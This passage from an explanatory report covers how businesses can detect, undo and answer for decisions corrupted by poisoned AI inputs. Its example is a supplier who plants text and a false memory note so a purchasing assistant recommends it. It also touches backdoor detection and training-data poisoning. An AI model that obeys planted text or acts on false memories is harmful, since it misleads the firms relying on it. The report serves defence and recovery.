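| Search for known attack phrases | None | 0% |
| Source check | None | 0% |
| Model judges each message before saving | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Model judges each memory before use | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |

The test treated every message as coming from the user, so the source check had nothing to block. It would have far more to block in a firm's inbox.

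No defence made the agent's answers detectably less accurate, though the study could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The check before use withheld at least one memory in 14.9 per cent of questions. When an auditor reviewed 50 of these memories, only 2 had content that justified withholding them. The agent usually managed without the others, perhaps because they didn't matter to the question. Such a loss might matter more to an employee whose assistant forgets that the firm needs a supplier with a local office.

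Judging a memory when it is used may also be harder than judging the original message. In Bhowmik's set-up, the model saw only a short saved string, with no question and no surrounding conversation. Storing a memory's source and date with it would give both the software and the employee more information for judging it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a single digit in the file, the hash changes and the check fails.

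If B signs its bid, C can't raise its price in the firm's document store without invalidating the signature. Signing a model file gives the same protection against a swapped or edited model. It would expose the medical model that researchers altered directly, but only if the user checked for the original developer's signature, because whoever uploaded the altered copy could add a valid signature of their own.

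Hashes can also protect training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined large image collections that developers share as lists of web addresses. Some addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a collection. If the list includes a hash of each original image, the developer's software can reject replacements. It will also reject a harmless image that a site has resized or recompressed, so the developer loses some usable data.

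Signing takes little computing, but the signer has to guard the secret key and replace it if someone steals it. The firm also needs to know which public key belongs to B, because an impostor can sign a fake bid with their own key.

Even a genuine signature doesn't show that the signed content is accurate. If C signs a bid full of false claims, the signature proves only that the claims are C's. If a developer collects 250 poisoned web pages and then signs the finished data set, the signature protects those pages from alteration along with the rest of the data. The same applies to fabricated loans that a lender accepts before it signs its records.

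### Matching defences to attacks

| Defence | Planted documents | Memory poisoning | Poisoned training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance training | Stops most hidden instructions but not false facts | Helps against crude instructions, less against trained attacks | No protection | Mostly the developer's computing |
| Input filters | Catch recognisable instructions and miss plausible claims | Miss most politely worded false notes | Can remove known bad material before training | False alarms |
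| CaMeL and FIDES | Block forbidden actions but not false reports | Can limit what a note influences, if its source label survives | No protection against what the model has already learned | Fewer completed tasks, more tokens and rules to write |
| Separate answers and voting | Works if independent honest sources have a large enough majority | Little use for a preference that only the employee can confirm | Works against a few false records, with a separate model for each group | More model calls or more training, and lost minority evidence |
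| AM-Sentry and SENTINEL | Not designed for this | Large reductions in tests, but weak or untested against attackers who know the defence | No protection | Some lost memories; AM-Sentry also needs extra model calls |
| Signatures and hashes | Detect changes to a signed document but not lies in the original | Detect later edits to a signed note but not a false note | Detect later changes but not poison present at signing | Key management, and rejection of harmless changes |

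## How can a business detect, undo and answer for corrupted decisions?

Suppose every defence misses supplier C's text. The assistant recommends C, and on 1 July the firm starts a three-year contract at $5,000 a month, $1,000 more than B charges. The assistant keeps working normally, so the firm will learn of the problem only if someone checks.

### Detection when no alarm goes off

A business can check for corruption by asking the model questions with known answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses this method to detect models with a backdoor. It records four normal answers to each of ten easy questions, such as the capital of France. It then adds two of the questions to every prompt and flags any response whose meaning differs too much from the recorded answers. Because the test questions share a prompt with any trigger, they can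 expose a backdoor that scrambles everything the model writes. They would not expose C, because its text about payroll would not change the model's answer about the capital of France.

The firm therefore needs test questions close to its real decisions. An employee could determine B's set-up fee and the right winner of an old tender by hand, then ask the assistant for both every week. The firm should run the tests from employees' own accounts, because a false note saved in one employee's account won't affect answers in another's.

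A firm can also test the assistant with questions its files don't answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) includes 18 of these in its test set. Any response other than declining counts as a failure, even a correct answer, because the model must have relied on its training instead of the documents. Suppose the firm believes its files contain nothing about B's reliability, but the assistant reports that B failed three times. Either the model supplied the claim itself or someone has added a document. The firm can tell which from a record of what the system retrieved.

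Comparing answers with an independent source is more direct. A reference database did this well in the medical poisoning study. For payroll suppliers, a person has to do the checking. If a share p of decisions is corrupt and the firm checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example, corruption affected 5 per cent of a wholesaler's 40 daily purchasing decisions. The wholesaler would need to check 59 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a corrupted one, or 299 if the corruption rate were 1 per cent. Two checks a day would find the first corrupted decision after about ten days on average, early enough to avoid most of the $360,000 loss. Checking at that rate for 90 days would cost $18,000, at $100 a check. A single corrupted decision may look like an ordinary mistake, though, so the checker should also look at who benefited.

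Monitoring for shifts in recommendations costs less, because software can count how often each supplier wins. Suppose one supplier normally wins 10 per cent of the wholesaler's decisions, or about 28 of the 280 made in a week. With only chance variation, the weekly count would usually fall between 18 and 38. If the corruption sends an extra 5 per cent of all decisions to that supplier, the count rises to about 42, which is worth investigating. A high count doesn't prove an attack, though, because the supplier may have cut its prices.

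The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its rule of thumb for such changes is that abrupt, dramatic ones suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest data drift, in which the world gradually comes to differ from the data a model learned from. The rule is reasonable for a first guess, but an attacker can exploit it by adding a few bad records at each retraining. It also doesn't help with the payroll contract, because that was a single decision and there is no trend to examine.

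For saved memories, the simplest check is for employees to read the list and delete anything they never said. This works for a note saying that the employee trusts C, but less well for notes that look harmless individually. *MemAudit* (2026) automates the search, but only once someone has noticed a bad result, so it helps more with repair than with discovery. It estimates how much each memory contributed to that result, looks for memories that fit oddly with the rest, and ranks the suspicious ones for removal. Removing them substantially reduced the attack's success in both short question answering and longer tasks.

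*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) points out that scanning memory continuously takes considerable time and computing power. Reviewing it monthly, and again before any large decision, would be a sensible compromise for most firms.

### What a decision log should contain

An investigator needs to know what the assistant read on the day it gave its answer. Asking the question again may not help, because C could have cleaned up its website and the vendor could have changed the model.

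| Record | Payroll example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Question, user and time | An employee asks for a comparison on 9 June | Shows when the bad answer appeared |
| Retrieved passages, with copies and sources | C's bid, C's website and three others | Identifies the text behind the answer |
| Saved notes in the prompt | "Trusts C on payroll" | Separates a bad memory from a bad document |
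| Model version, system prompt and tool results | The vendor's May release | Shows whether the system itself changed |
| Answer, decision and approver | C recommended, purchasing manager signs | Connects the answer to a contract |
| Later uses of the answer | A second AI system cites the filed comparison | Finds decisions further down the line |

The copies matter most, since a bare web address leads only to whatever C has published there now.

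*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, a tool that takes a question, a wrong answer and the logged list of retrieved passages. It finds the passage that best explains the answer, then narrows it down to a short run of characters. It works without information about how the attacker planted the text. But someone still has to recognise that the answer is wrong, and the passage responsible for it may not be false.

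A log also makes the clean-up cheaper. If it shows that only 400 of the wholesaler's 3,600 decisions used the corrupted record, the review costs $40,000 instead of $360,000.

Logs may hold salaries, bids and private messages, so the firm has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. A log is of little use if an attacker can edit it, so the NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes. Software can add entries to such a record but can't alter old ones undetected.

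### Undoing the payroll decision

Suppose that on 1 October a finance employee meets one of B's customers and hears that B's system has never failed. The firm should first save the evidence and suspend any power the assistant has to buy or pay without approval, then work through the recovery in order.

**Finding when the corruption began.** From the log of the June comparison, the firm can trace two earlier events. On 12 March an employee clicked the button on C's blog, which saved the false note, and on 20 May the firm uploaded C's bid. The employee filed the comparison on 9 June as "Payroll supplier review". The investigation should go back to 12 March, because the note could have influenced other answers from then on.

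To remove the source of the corruption, the firm deletes the note, moves C's bid out of the assistant's reach, and blocks both C's website and the comparison site that C secretly owns. It should keep copies of everything in case of a dispute.

Removing the poisoned passages once may not be enough, because other passages then move up into the top five, and C may have planted some of those too. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore repeats the search for each question until no poisoned text remains among the top results. The firm also has to rebuild the index, because in the ConfusedPilot demonstration Copilot kept using a report for a time after it was deleted.

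**Restoring clean data.** Restoring the latest backup would bring the corruption back.

| Backup | False note | C's bid | Filed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No | No | No |
| 1 April | Yes | No | No |
| 1 June | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the March backup is clean, and restoring it in full would wipe out seven months of genuine work. It is better to use it for comparison, review what has changed since, and remove the bad items one by one. If the firm keeps backups for only 90 days, its oldest one on 1 October dates from early July and contains all three bad items.

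An AI agent's memory can be harder to clean than documents. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* describes a loop in which an agent takes a harmful action, nobody penalises it, and the agent saves the action as a successful experience. Deleting the original false note leaves that later record in place, so the firm should also look for notes the agent wrote after using the false one.

A lender with a poisoned credit model has to remove the false loan records and retrain, or return to a model trained before those records were added. It should then test the new model's decisions as well as its facts, because Tian and Rizoiu found that correcting the facts does not always repair the decisions. A firm that rents its model can't retrain it, so it can only ask the vendor for another version or switch models.

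**Reopening the decisions.** The firm compares A, B and C again from clean sources, preferably with someone who was not involved in June. It also finds every later answer that cited the filed comparison, such as one about using C for pension payments.

If B now wins, the firm still has to decide whether leaving C is worthwhile. On 1 October the contract has 33 months to run, so switching would save $33,000 in fees. If C charges $15,000 for early termination and moving the payroll costs $10,000, the firm would save $8,000 overall, before counting any difference in reliability. If it had found out after two years, only $12,000 of savings would remain and it would lose money by leaving. Switching breaks even with 25 months left on the contract. C would still have the salary and bank details it has received, so the firm should demand their deletion.

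### Checks that match the stakes

Recovery is expensive enough that some checks before a decision pay for themselves. Let c be the cost of a check, p the chance that the decision is corrupt, d the chance that the check catches this, and L the loss it would prevent. The check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

For instance, if a check costs $100 and catches 80 per cent of corrupt decisions, and 0.5 per cent of decisions are corrupt, L has to exceed $25,000. Nobody knows p with any precision, so the result is only a starting point for setting a limit.

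| Decision | Proportionate check |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent purchases | Check a random sample against outside prices |
| Changed bank details | Phone the supplier on a number already on file |
| Possible loss above $25,000 | Confirm each decisive claim with two independent sources |
| Long contract or access to staff data | Also have a second person form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation |

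The phone number must come from the firm's own records. A number in the email could belong to the thief, and so could one that an assistant finds online, since AI answers have included fake customer service numbers. This precaution works even if nobody spots the forgery, because the real supplier knows whether it has changed banks.

Two sources count as independent only if neither copied the other and neither depends on C. The firm should find at least one of them without the assistant's help. In the payroll case, an employee could phone a customer of B whom no supplier had recommended, and ask an auditor or industry body about outages. That might take an afternoon and could prevent an overpayment of $36,000.

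The firm should have a few strict rules for payments and large contracts and check only a sample of other decisions, so that approval requests are few enough for employees to read.

### What official guidance recommends

The May 2025 joint guidance *AI Data Security* advises organisations that use AI systems in their daily work to choose reliable sources, record where data came from, sign revisions, and monitor inputs and outputs. If a training database fails its certificate check, the developer should stop the training run and audit the whole database for changes.

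Most of the advice concerns training data, but some of it, such as logging the path data takes through the system, also applies to a purchasing assistant. For material collected from the web, the guidance suggests trusting a claim only when it appears on many different sites. This makes an attack harder, but C can meet the test by running several sites of its own or getting others to repeat one story.

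The guidance also suggests adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but says this works only during training and only against small numbers of them. Souly and colleagues' later 250-document study casts doubt on this method for backdoors. Finding and removing the poisoned examples is safer.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) cover response and recovery in more detail in NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. They describe recovery at three levels of difficulty: restoring data or replacing credentials, going back to an older version of the software, and retraining the model completely. They warn that older models may have the same flaw as the current one, and that firms may need to track which version of a data set trained which model.

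The draft still gives little guidance on corrupted business decisions. It recommends testing backups for poisoning, preserving logs of inputs and outputs, and checking restored models for leftover poison, but it does so under AI used for cyber defence. For ordinary AI systems, several of the matching entries say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The recovery section covers restoring systems and informing people but has no step for reopening decisions that relied on bad output, so a firm using the draft would have to add one.

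The profile's name has since changed. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The project page is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, but the document it links to keeps the old title. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, NIST held working sessions in April and May, and the page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile is therefore still a preliminary draft, and it is voluntary.

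### The EU AI Act and the duty to report

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It mentions poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Manipulated output therefore counts as a security problem under the article even when the system stays online.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

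The first list includes employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A tool that screens job applicants or scores people for loans could therefore fall under Article 15, but an assistant that compares payroll suppliers generally would not. The main obligations fall on the provider that develops the system, though a lender that builds its own credit model could be both provider and user.

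The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. They have between 2 and 15 days to do so, depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it probably has little practical effect until then.

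An incident can be serious without interrupting any service. Agent Liability EU, a guide for businesses, lists the qualifying harms as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. A poisoned hiring model that discriminated unlawfully might qualify even if it ran without interruption, but overpaying for payroll would not.

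Other laws may apply sooner. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, counts unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, as well as theft or loss. If an employee of the lender changes 11 borrowers' records from "default" to "repaid", the lender may have to tell the regulator, depending on the risk to the people concerned. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in important sectors such as energy and health, serious financial loss can make an incident significant, as can disruption.

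The US securities regulator's 2023 disclosure rule for listed companies defined a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. Tampering with supplier records could meet that definition if the effect on the company was material. A false page on C's own website probably would not, because C was authorised to publish it. State breach laws mostly concern outsiders who obtain personal information.

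The payroll firm therefore probably has no duty to report C's planted text to a regulator. Existing contracts may still require it to tell its auditors, insurer or customers.

### Who bears the loss?

The firm will usually bear the loss at first, because it signed the contract. It can then try to recover money from C, the AI supplier or an insurer.

C is the obvious party to sue. In many legal systems, a buyer can claim damages or cancel a contract if a seller's false statement led it to sign. The saved copy of C's bid would help prove what C said, and the log would help prove that the statement influenced the decision. C might argue that no human at the firm read the statement. A hidden instruction to rank C first fits this kind of case less easily because it states no fact, though a court might treat it as another form of deception. A legal claim is also worth little if C is insolvent or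 difficult to sue.

The AI supplier's liability depends mainly on the contract. Business software contracts commonly disclaim the accuracy of output, exclude indirect losses and cap damages at roughly a year's fees. If the firm pays $18,000 a year for its assistant, such a cap would limit recovery to half of a $36,000 overpayment, even if the firm proved the supplier was at fault. The supplier would also point out that the firm uploaded the bid. A buyer with enough bargaining power should ask for access to retrieval logs, notice of model changes and help with investigations, which may be worth more than a higher cap.

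New EU law does little to change this. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, but not companies for bad deals. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

A firm also has to answer to people its AI system has misled. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but the same argument would probably also fail for a lender whose manipulated AI system wrongly refused an applicant.

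Cyber insurance is poorly suited to covering losses from corrupted decisions. Policies differ, but they commonly pay for outages, data recovery, extortion and the consequences of stolen data, often only after unauthorised access or a security failure. The table shows how typical policy wording would apply to four losses.

| Loss | Likely insurance position |
|---|---|
| Ransomware stops work for six days | Cyber policy pays for lost income after a waiting period, and for restoring data |
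| An intruder changes B's price in the firm's files | Cyber policy may pay for the investigation and repair, but probably not for the worse contract |
| An assistant reports a thief's bank details and an employee pays | Crime policy or fraud extension may pay, often up to a lower limit |
| C's website misleads the assistant and the firm overpays | Probably no cover, since there was no break-in, outage or stolen money |

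Fraud insurance often pays out only if the firm confirmed new bank details by phone, so a firm that skips the call can lose both the payment and the claim.

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI performance. Munich Re's aiSure, for example, can pay out when an AI system performs below an agreed standard. That could suit a lender whose model's error rate rises measurably, but an assistant that gives one bad recommendation may still meet the standard on average. Before relying on any policy, a firm should ask the insurer in writing whether it covers financial loss from manipulated AI output when nobody broke in and no system stopped working.
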